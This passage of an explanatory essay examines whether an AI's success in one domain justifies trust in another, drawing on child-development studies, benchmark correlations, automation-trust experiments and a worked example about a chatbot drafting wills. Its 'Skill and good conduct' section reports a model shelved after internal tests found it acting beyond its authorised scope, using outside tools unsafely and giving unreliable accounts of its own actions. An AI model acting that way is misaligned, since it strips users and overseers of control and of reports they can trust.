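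A second study replaced the expert with a woman who knew less about dogs than anyone else and called them cats. The children preferred a neutral speaker to her on both dogs and objects. Their distrust of her spread to a new subject, although their trust in the expert had not. This is called a horn effect. Hermes et al. (2018) likewise conclude that when children apply a judgment of someone's competence in one subject to another, they mostly do so to avoid incompetent people. The children's caution may have been reasonable, since an adult who calls a dog a cat has failed at something almost everyone can do.

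Some earlier results point the other way. In a 1994 study by Taylor and colleagues, which Koenig and Jaswal describe, 4-year-olds said that a child known as an "animal expert" would know how a carburettor works, though they did not think that they themselves or an ordinary classmate would. In a 1990 study by Stipek and Daniels, kindergarteners expected a "smart" classmate to be better than a less smart one at jumping hurdles and sharing cookies as well as schoolwork. A general word like "smart" may lead to broader conclusions than a few correct answers do.

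### When do listeners keep subjects apart?

Listeners are less likely to apply a speaker's reputation on one subject to another when they have better evidence to go on. In a later experiment by Brosseau-Liard and Birch, two speakers disagreed about what was in a box. Children aged four and five believed whichever speaker had looked inside, even if she had previously named objects wrongly.

But having the evidence isn't always enough. Marks and colleagues' participants had seen for themselves who was good at shapes, and political agreement still affected their judgment. The results probably differed from the quiz's because the quiz took less effort. Quiz players could look up the relevant count when they needed it, while participants in the shape experiment had to remember two separate records for each of four sources over 160 trials. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because in the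 second run the people who passed the screening test had answered 92% of the attention checks correctly. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* distinguishes trust based on a quick overall impression from trust based on a reasoned assessment of ability. People may fall back on the overall impression when separate records are hard to keep, but neither experiment tested this by varying the effort required.

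Whether people take such advice also depends on how alike the two subjects seem. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) showed 4-year-olds one person who knew what was hidden inside an object and another who knew what was hidden on its back. Children preferred to learn the object's name from the person who knew about its inside. That fits other evidence that children think an object's inside helps determine what kind of thing it is. Adults also judge which kinds of knowledge go together, but they can be wrong when they know little about either field. Brand and colleagues suggest that someone unfamiliar with science may regard a biologist and a physicist simply as scientists, and so ask the biologist about physics.

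When listeners know nothing about a speaker's record, they judge by whatever else they can observe. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, had 225 children aged 4 to 11 choose between two speakers who used made-up words. One made empty statements that had to be true, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", while the other said that a dibleur was a bird. The children preferred to learn from the more informative speaker, although they could not tell whether she was right, and switched only when her claims were clearly false. The 4-year-olds in Taylor and colleagues' study also had little information, since they were judging a single expert and had no mechanic to choose instead.

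## How much should success in one domain raise trust in another?

When two abilities are positively correlated, evidence of one is also evidence of the other. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the correlation, which Cooper called true halo. A 4-year-old who expects an animal expert to understand carburettors is probably wrong, but her reasoning isn't foolish.

### A worked example

Suppose testers could measure every chatbot's ability to correct grammar and to draft wills, each on a scale where 0 is the average chatbot and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose also that the two abilities are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and that predictions of one from the other are equally uncertain for good and bad chatbots. If the correlation between them is r, a chatbot that scores a in grammar has an expected score of r·a in wills, and its actual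 score varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1−r²).

If r is 0.6, a chatbot that scores 3 in grammar, as only about one in 740 would, has an expected score of 1.8 in wills, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If an adequate will requires a score of at least 1, the requirement is one standard deviation below the chatbot's expected score. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the chatbot has about an 84% chance of meeting it.

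| Correlation (r) | Expected score in wills | Standard deviation | Chance of an adequate will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |

The bottom row also gives the chance for a chatbot whose grammar nobody has seen. So a woman may be right to trust a chatbot more with her will because it corrected her grammar well. She makes a mistake only if her trust rises more than r justifies.

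Success in several domains is much better evidence than success in one. If every pair of domains correlates at 0.2, the chance of an adequate will is 34% given a score of 3 in one other domain and 76% given scores of 3 in five other domains.

### When is the chance high enough?

Whether an 84% chance of an adequate will is good enough depends on the cost of a bad one. Suppose an adequate will from the chatbot saves the woman £100 compared with paying a lawyer, while a bad one costs her family £900. The expected saving is then £84 and the expected loss is £144, so she would do better to pay the lawyer.

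She breaks even when the chance of success, p, satisfies 100p = 900(1−p), which gives p = 90%. More generally, if a bad delegation loses c times what a good one gains, delegating is worthwhile only when p exceeds c/(c+1). For a chatbot that scores 3 in grammar, the correlation r would have to be about 0.66 for p to reach 90%, so even 0.6 is not enough.

By contrast, if a bad travel plan does only as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 50%, and any r above one third is enough. The same success in grammar can therefore justify letting a chatbot plan a trip but not write a will, even if both abilities correlate equally with grammar.

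### Why a demonstration deserves a discount

The calculation assumes that the woman knows the chatbot's true ability in grammar. Often people see only a demonstration chosen because the system did well. If a developer runs a system many times and publishes the best run, the result reflects luck as well as ability. If she infers a score of 3 from a demonstration but the true score is 2, the chance that the chatbot writes an adequate will at r = 0.6 falls from 84% to 60%.

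Published test scores can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The test questions may also have appeared in models' training data. Kearns adds that trivial changes to a question, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift performance drastically.

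The choice of domain matters too, even if the score is accurate. When a developer shows a system's best domain out of 20, viewers can infer that it does no better in the other 19. If every pair of domains correlates at 0.6, this lowers the chance that the system is adequate in a given one of the others from 84% to about 75%. Selection can also work against a system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suspects that tests on which the top models do badly attract extra attention, so someone who mostly reads about AI failures may need to adjust their trust upward.

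A second reason for caution is that the woman's estimate of r, the correlation between writing skill and legal knowledge, probably comes from people, who often acquire both through a long education. Chatbots acquire them differently, so the correlation among chatbots could be higher or lower. Even a correlation measured on other chatbots may not hold for a new one with different training.

The scale is also partly arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on scales of AI capability, so three standard deviations, unlike three metres, is not a natural unit. The percentages here illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate how well any real chatbot drafts wills.

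### Correlations among human tests and AI benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers often summarise this pattern with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human tests. If a dozen tests all correlated equally, this would mean correlations of about 0.35 to 0.56, which would give a chance of between a half and four fifths in the worked example.

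AI models show the same pattern more strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests were positively correlated and shared a general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Epoch AI relies on this correlation to combine scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

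The table applies several recent estimates of r to the worked example, where the grammar score is 3 and the required score is 1. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot and counted the same model at different effort settings as separate configurations.

| Source | What it compared | Typical correlation | Chance of adequacy at that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 0.82 | Over 99% |
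| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | The same models | 0.71 | 95% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations on 12 benchmarks | 0.79 | 99% |
| Epoch AI | Pairs of benchmarks from its database | 0.73 | 96% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models on 19 tasks | 0.64 | 88% |
| Kearns, after controlling for model size | The same models | 0.48 | 69% |

Most of these figures are above the 90% threshold. Taken at face value, they are a good reason to trust a model that excels at one thing to do well at another. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as highly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

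However, the unadjusted correlations overstate how much a user learns from one success. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but a teacher who already knows that a girl is eight learns little about her vocabulary from her height. Release dates have a similar effect on AI models. Epoch AI points out that models released far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. A user who knows her model is current already expects it to beat older ones at most things, so a good performance in grammar should raise her trust only by what she learns from it beyond that.

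Estimates of what remains after such adjustments differ. Krakauer removed the trend over time and still found an average correlation of 0.71. Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, a measure of a model's size, and found 0.48. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for this drop included zero. Krakauer's newest group of models had an average correlation of only 0.43, but this is weak evidence because the group contained just four models.

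Zhu also tested prediction more directly, by hiding the scores on one benchmark and estimating them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or work with software tools, release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variance, while the average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77%. Test results therefore help predict performance elsewhere, beyond what a model's age does. But eleven benchmark scores are far more evidence than one impressive answer, and the eleven included other benchmarks of professional work.

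An average correlation also hides large differences between pairs of tasks. In Kearns's data, two tasks that both involved recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, but a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11. With a correlation of 0.11, the chance of adequacy in the worked example would be 25%. A user who wants a will needs to know the correlation between grammar and law, which she can't infer from either figure.

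### Is there one ability behind the scores?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways such correlations could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and models improve at many things together only because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

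The difference matters most for tasks that developers have neglected. In the deep world, a model that excels at mathematics and coding should also be better at drafting wills, even if nobody trained it for law. In the contingent world, it will be better only if developers worked on legal drafting too, and correlations between popular benchmarks won't show whether they did.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern in the scores. It nicknamed this pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models with high Claudiness were good at using software to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although such training might also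 improve other abilities.

Factor analysis can't settle this on its own, partly because its results depend on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that an earlier study of language models found three factors, while another found one. It argues that tests must cover most of the relevant abilities before anyone can draw conclusions about their structure, and that researchers may not yet know what those abilities are for AI.

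### Uneven capability

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. The model scored 62.7% on a very different test, ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize designed the test's unfamiliar interactive puzzles to measure how well an AI agent adapts as it goes along. People have solved every environment in the test, according to ARC Prize's March 2026 paper on it.

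Anyone would expect a person capable of that mathematics to manage the puzzles. The business academic Ethan Mollick calls this uneven profile of abilities "jagged". A profile can be jagged even when scores in the two domains are very highly correlated across AI models, because the correlation depends on how models compare with each other and not on whether any of them is good enough. If every model is much better at mathematics than at puzzles, the best at mathematics may also be the best at puzzles and still fail at them. In the worked example, this corresponds to a higher required score. With r = 0.79 and a grammar score of 3, the chance of an adequate will is 99% if the required score is 1, but only 15% if it is 3.

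The contrast between Astra's two scores is less reliable than it looks, because the second score depends heavily on the model's harness, the software around it. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the one for comparing models from different companies.

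OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the model's memory. One of the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed old material when space ran short. With both on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

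Some apparent gaps in a model's ability are therefore gaps in the product built around it. This doesn't help a user whose product lacks those features, since she relies on the whole system. It also means success in one product is weaker evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

### Skill and good conduct

A person who gives a system authority needs it to be skilful and to respect the limits of its permission. If someone allows a chatbot only to rebook trains, they need to know that it won't book hotels or use services they never approved. Its success at finding trains is not direct evidence that it will respect those limits.

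OpenAI gave a clear example of the difference in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

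The improvement and the problem may be connected. Digital Trends reported that the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. If persistence helps a model succeed but also leads it to do things it isn't permitted to do, the correlation between skill and good conduct could be negative. With r = −0.2, a skill score of 3 would lower the chance of adequate conduct in the worked example from 16% to 5%.

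One comparison between two models can't establish a correlation, and the details come from press reports of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also seems to think it can improve the conduct without giving up the skill. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Still, the case shows that greater skill doesn't guarantee better conduct, so anyone who grants a model authority needs separate evidence of each.

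### Domains without checkable answers

Researchers can estimate the correlation r between grammar and wills only if they have reliable scores for many systems in both. Grammar is easy to mark, but a will that looks sound may fail years later because of a local rule about witnesses or a property the writer forgot to mention, and by then the chatbot that drafted it is long out of date.

The high correlations among benchmarks don't fill this gap, because people mostly build benchmarks for tasks they can grade. Developers can also see whether their work on such tasks is succeeding, which may be one reason the scores rise together. Performance on tasks without clear answers could lag behind, particularly in the contingent world, or it could keep pace, and existing benchmarks can't show which.

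Researchers could ask lawyers to grade a sample of wills, which would be slow and expensive but much better than guessing. The grades would need checking too, because a halo effect could lead lawyers to overrate fluently written wills, making the correlation between writing skill and legal skill look stronger than it is. Zhu raises a related concern about professional tasks in general and says studies of them should measure the validity of any automated grader.

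A user who doesn't know r should average the chances of success under each value she thinks possible, instead of treating a middle value as known. Suppose she thinks r is equally likely to be 0.79, as among Zhu's benchmarks, or 0.2. With a grammar score of 3, the chance of an adequate will is 99% in the first case and 34% in the second. Her overall chance is about 66%, so she should still pay the lawyer.

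## Does trust in a machine carry over from one task to the next?

When abilities at two tasks are correlated, a machine's success at one justifies some extra trust in it at the other. Decades before today's AI chatbots, researchers began testing how much trust people actually transfer, because pilots and plant operators often watch several automated aids at once, any of which may fail.

### One faulty aid among several

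If one of an operator's four automated aids begins to make mistakes, she may lose some trust in that aid alone (component-specific trust) or in all four (system-wide trust).

The plant-control studies that Lee and See discuss supported the idea that people trust each component of a system separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes the same result in studies from the early 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems.

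Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found that people using two automated aids seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system, rather than judging each aid separately. The 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while watching two gauges, each with an aid that reported faults. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that each aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable in the journal version of this work.

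Someone who averages like this trusts the better aid too little and the worse one too much. If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 75%, they treat both as 87.5% reliable. The researchers mostly discuss the trust that the better aid loses, but the worse aid's gain is closer to a halo effect, because it gets credit for what another part of the system did well.

A single bad aid makes up half of a two-gauge system, so later experiments used more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely followed a system-wide pattern.

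Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The faulty aid affected how people used the perfect ones, more so when it gave false alarms than when it missed real faults. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) is a journal article on the same design. If people had averaged the eight aids, they would have treated each as about 96% reliable, which is 4 points too low for the perfect aids and 26 points too high for the faulty one.

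However, people seldom average their trust across aids completely. Lopez and colleagues note that in most of these experiments the reliable aids lost less trust than the faulty one, so people did tell the aids apart to some extent. Making the aids look different doesn't seem to be enough to stop the spread. In a 2018 experiment, trust spread between four drones even when they had different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

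It isn't clear why the people in the pasteurisation plant kept their trust so specific. Practice may explain it, since those studies ran over several days and most others lasted less than an hour. Workload is another possible explanation. Many experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may have left them little choice but to rely on all of the automation or none of it. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly.

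### When the parts do different jobs

A faulty gauge is evidence about seven others that do the same job, especially if they might share software. Rice and colleagues studied devices with quite different jobs by asking 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had told everyone not to worry, while others read about a flight without this fault. All rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full.

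In both scenarios, the fault lowered trust in devices that had not failed. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust, but age, gender, income and experience with the technology did not predict the loss. The main statistical tests combined the failed device with the others, so they don't show how much of the loss spread to the devices that had not failed. The passengers' distrust may also have been reasonable, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect its landing gear. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants never had to decide whether to use a device.

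Lopez and colleagues ran an experiment with real choices, though not dangerous ones. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Then the living-room lights became only 60% reliable for 48 rounds, while the others stayed perfect. These were the average trust ratings, out of 100:

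| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only in the living room. With one voice, it fell there and rose by about 20 points in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed trust in the others. But the change was in the opposite direction from that in the gauge experiments. It looks more like a contrast effect, in which reliable lights seem better beside unreliable ones.

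They also consider whether these students were simply learning. The average ratings had started below 50 although the lights had not yet failed, so they had plenty of room to rise. But learning would not explain why the students with four voices learned nothing from the same lights. The difference between the groups may also matter less than it appears from the ratings, because the number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation.

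### A robot that picks up lemons

The most direct evidence on robots comes from Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, which extends their 2018 conference paper. They showed 32 people a robot doing one task and asked how much they trusted it to do another. In the household version of the experiment, a real one-armed robot picked up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup, or found its way around a room. In the driving version, participants rode in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car that parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

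Participants first sorted twelve tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. Next they watched two demonstrations from one group, such as easy picking tasks, and either both demonstrations succeeded or both failed. The failures were mild: the arm missed the object, or the car stopped short of the parking space. Participants then rated their trust in the robot on the same three tasks again.

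In the household version, people's trust in the demonstrated task differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in another task in the same category, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task in the other category. The demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks in the same category than for tasks in the other one. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle of soda trusted it with a can of crisps because the shapes were similar.

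Trust in the other category also changed, and the change was significantly above zero in both versions. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust transfers even between unlike tasks. However, they define the change as the size of the difference between two ratings, ignoring its direction. If one person's rating drifts from 5 to 4 for no reason and another's from 4 to 5, the average change is 1, not 0. A test against zero therefore can't distinguish transfer from random drift. The finding that trust changes more for similar tasks is much safer, because drift should affect both categories about equally.

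Another result suggests that people also have some trust in the robot as a whole. Participants' scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at .93 to .94 with their trust in the robot on tasks that matched the demonstrated ones in category and difficulty. For tasks in the other category, the correlation was only .5 to .6. General trust therefore helps predict how someone will judge the robot on an unfamiliar task, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The sorting exercise may have encouraged people to keep the categories apart, so general trust might have mattered more without it.

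Among people who saw the car succeed, trust also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in an easier task differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. So someone who saw the car merge into traffic would also trust it on an empty road, but seeing it succeed on an empty road did much less to make people trust it to merge. Soh and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the household version. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but that result fell short of their threshold for significance.

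The asymmetry makes sense if the same tasks are hard for every robot. But only about 15 people in each version saw successes, and each saw just two, on tasks where they had nothing at stake.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues propose a function τ(x) that takes a task x and gives a person's trust in the robot at that task, from 0 to 1. This falls between treating trust as a single number, which every success would raise for all tasks, and giving each task its own number, in which case trust would never spread.

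The model needs a map of tasks on which similar ones lie close together. The researchers built this map from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to the contexts in which people use them, so "pick up a lemon" starts out near "pick up an apple". The model then learns from people's ratings which differences between tasks matter for trust.

In the Bayesian version of the model, each task has a hidden score that can be any number, and a curve converts it into trust between 0 and 1. When a person sees the robot do task x, the score of another task x′ changes in proportion to the similarity of the two:

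k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

Here d is the distance between the tasks on the learned map. The similarity is 1 for the same task, 0.78 at half a unit, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two. If a first success raises the robot's score for lemons by 1 point, it raises the score for a task half a unit away by 0.78 points and for a task two units away by only 0.02. All tasks would be at the same point on the map if trust were purely system-wide, and very far apart if it were purely component-specific.

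This similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't on its own explain the asymmetry between easy and hard tasks. Soh and colleagues add the person's expectations from before the demonstration, for example by starting the model with an imaginary past success and an imaginary past failure. A hard task then begins with a low score. Success at an easy task raises that score, but perhaps not enough for the person to trust the robot with the hard one.

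They tested this model alongside a neural network and a hybrid of the two, on people and tasks the models had not seen. The table shows the average error of the hybrid and two simpler models as a percentage of the trust scale.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is constant | 25% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| One trust level for all tasks, which changes with success and failure | 18% | 21% | 20% | 22% |
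| Trust differs by task (hybrid) | 16% | 17% | 16% | 16% |

Letting trust differ by task helped, most of all with new tasks. But a single changing level of trust gave between half and three quarters of the improvement over constant trust. This share probably overstates how general people's trust is, because two of the three tasks each person rated came from the demonstrated category, where a single level works well.

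The map is also limited by its reliance on the words used to describe each task. After the robot had avoided obstacles but failed a lemon-picking task, the model predicted reasonable trust levels of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana, but an implausibly high 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues ran the fullest test with a chatbot-like assistant. They wanted to measure carry-over, or how much the beliefs people form on one task influence their initial beliefs about the next. Each of their 240 American participants answered ten questions on each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips, and answering general-knowledge questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel questions and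 90% of the picture questions. Across participants, each task came first, second and third equally often.

Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant's next answer would be right. For every question, they chose to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and gave a new estimate. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

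To measure carry-over, Biswas and colleagues used a regression of this form:

first belief in the new task = β × last belief in the previous task + task type + position in the order + the person's general level

Their estimate of β was 0.30, with a standard error of 0.04. Suppose two people are about to start the travel task. One has just finished grammar believing that the assistant is right 40% of the time, and the other believes it is right 70% of the time. The regression predicts that the second person will expect accuracy in travel to be 9 percentage points higher than the first person does. A simpler regression, without the term for each person's general level, gave 0.43, or a difference of 13 points. They summarize these two estimates by saying that each 10 points of belief in one task adds 3 to 4 points to the next.

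Participants also expected nearly the same accuracy in all three tasks when they began. Among those with the same last belief, first beliefs were 0.5 points lower for travel and 2.5 points lower for pictures than for grammar, and both differences could be due to chance. Real accuracy was 30 points higher for travel and 60 points higher for pictures than for grammar. In Lee and See's terms, trust started with very little functional specificity, although participants did not yet have any evidence for distinguishing between the tasks.

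### Slow learning within a task

A wrong first belief would matter little if people corrected it quickly. To see whether participants did, Biswas and colleagues compared their changes in belief with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Under this rule, how much someone should change a belief depends on how firmly she holds it. The researchers worked out how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking what they would believe if the next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong.

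Suppose a woman thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time. She says that she would go up to 64% after a correct answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. Those replies fit someone whose belief is worth nine earlier observations. After t answers, the Bayesian change is

(outcome − current Bayesian estimate) / (9 + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a correct first answer this gives (1 − 0.6)/10, a rise of 4 points. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, so she would typically rise by 2.

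When people update that slowly, a belief carried over from one task can last through the whole of the next. If the same woman expected 70% accuracy in grammar and saw three correct answers out of ten, her estimate would fall to 49% under Bayes' rule. If she updated half as fast, she would still expect about 60%, twice the actual rate.

The estimate of one half is probably a little low. The Bayesian benchmark is built from people's replies to hypothetical questions, and noise in those replies makes the relation between the benchmark and people's actual changes of belief look weaker than it is. The strictest rules for usable replies left 3,430 changes of belief in the analysis. Looser rules, which kept up to 6,560, gave estimates of 0.47 to 0.49, so the result doesn't depend on which replies the researchers excluded.

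### How much of the carry-over is real?

Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over of trust as irrational because they assume that a rational person would start each task afresh. That is correct only if a system's abilities are unrelated, and the test scores of real AI models suggest that they are related. A participant who expected some relation was unlucky in this experiment, because anyone who had just seen the assistant get 90% right could only go on to a task in which it got 30% or 60%.

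A more serious problem is that the correlation between successive beliefs may partly come from stable rating habits. Some people give high numbers to everything, so they would end one task and begin the next with high estimates even if they had learned nothing from the first. This experiment provides good evidence of such differences. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a first estimate about 8 points higher. The regression includes a term for each person's general level, but with only two transitions per person it can't separate habit from learning very well.

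The article's appendix contains several checks on this. The table gives the change in first belief for every 10 points of each predictor.

| Predictor | Change in first belief on the next task |
|---|---|
| Last belief (main regression) | 3.0 |
| Last belief (no term for the person's general level) | 4.3 |
| Last belief, comparing each person only with herself | 0.4 (could be chance) |
| Actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 |
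| Actual accuracy, with last belief also in the regression | 0.2 (could be chance) |

Comparing each person only with herself completely removes the effect of rating habits, and almost no carry-over remains. But this check makes carry-over look smaller than it is. Suppose a woman happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate. Because people learn slowly, she will probably end that task with a high estimate too. Her first estimate in the third task will then tend to look low compared with her first estimate in the second, just when her estimate at the end of the second task was high.

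The check with actual accuracy is the most useful because the experimenters set the assistant's accuracy and the order of the tasks, so participants' habits can't have affected either. Increasing accuracy on one task from 30% to 90% raised expectations for the next by about 5 points, which is very unlikely to be chance, so some of the carry-over is real.

The effect of the assistant's performance disappears when the regression also includes people's last belief about it. Biswas and colleagues take this to mean that subjective impressions matter and objective performance doesn't. A better reading is that performance works by changing impressions. People see the assistant do well, think more highly of it, and carry that opinion into the next task. Controlling for that opinion therefore removes the effect of performance.

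This also suggests why 60 points of accuracy made so little difference. A rough calculation from the published coefficients implies that they raised people's last beliefs by only about 10 points, and that about half of that increase carried over to the next task. If so, people learned little but carried over a large part of it. The calculation combines two kinds of regression and is too imprecise to settle how large the carry-over is, but it counts against the idea that the correlation is only habit.

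The effect of actual accuracy is still ambiguous, because every participant saw the assistant do badly at grammar and well at pictures. Participants who came from the picture task may have expected more of the assistant because it had been accurate, or because answering questions about pictures seems more impressive than spotting bad grammar. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have had to vary the assistant's accuracy at each task.

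### From belief to delegation

Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer when they had just rated it more likely to be right. By the main estimate, rating it 10 points higher would raise delegation from 50% to about 55%. The link was strongest in grammar and weakest with pictures, where people delegated often anyway. Confidence in their own answers made people delegate less, even among those who thought the assistant equally likely to be right.

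An assistant that is 60 points more accurate on one task gains about 5 points of belief at the start of the next. If the link between belief and delegation is causal, those 5 points raise the chance of delegation from 50% to about 52%, a small effect for such a large difference in performance. Biswas and colleagues did not test the whole chain directly or vary beliefs independently, so people who trust machines may simply give higher estimates and also delegate more.

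The effect could be larger or smaller with a real chatbot. Ten scripted questions give people little experience with an assistant, and someone who has used a chatbot successfully for a year may bring a much stronger belief to a new task. But participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which gave them an accurate view of the assistant's performance, while the woman who wants a will gets no such feedback.

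### Do users trust a chatbot differently for different tasks?

Surveys of real users show that trust clearly differs between tasks. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for explanations or finding references, and more for summarising than for entertainment. Their overall trust also correlated with their trust in it for particular tasks. The differences between tasks do not rule out carry-over, because a person can have a general opinion of a chatbot and adjust it for each task. The correlation does not prove carry-over either, because the same students supplied all the ratings and some may rate everything highly.

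*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that trust is "calibrated per task, not per agent". Twenty students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. Their trust averaged 3.10 for drafting an email and 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. Their desire to approve the agent's work first differed much more, at 4.65 for the email and 2.50 to 2.85 for those three tasks.

These students did not give the agent the same permission for every task. But the study compared tasks with different consequences and did not vary how well the agent had done on an earlier task, so it can't show whether success at one task would have raised trust in the others. Its explanation for the email result is that students were uncomfortable with an action they had not approved and could not undo. They could have felt that way even if they thought the agent's emails were excellent.

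## What do people conclude when an AI succeeds at something hard?

In the experiment by Soh and colleagues, people who saw a self-driving car manage a difficult manoeuvre tended to trust it with easier ones too, which is reasonable for a car. The same inference is riskier with a language model, which may solve a problem that most people can't and then get an easy one wrong.

### The human generalization function

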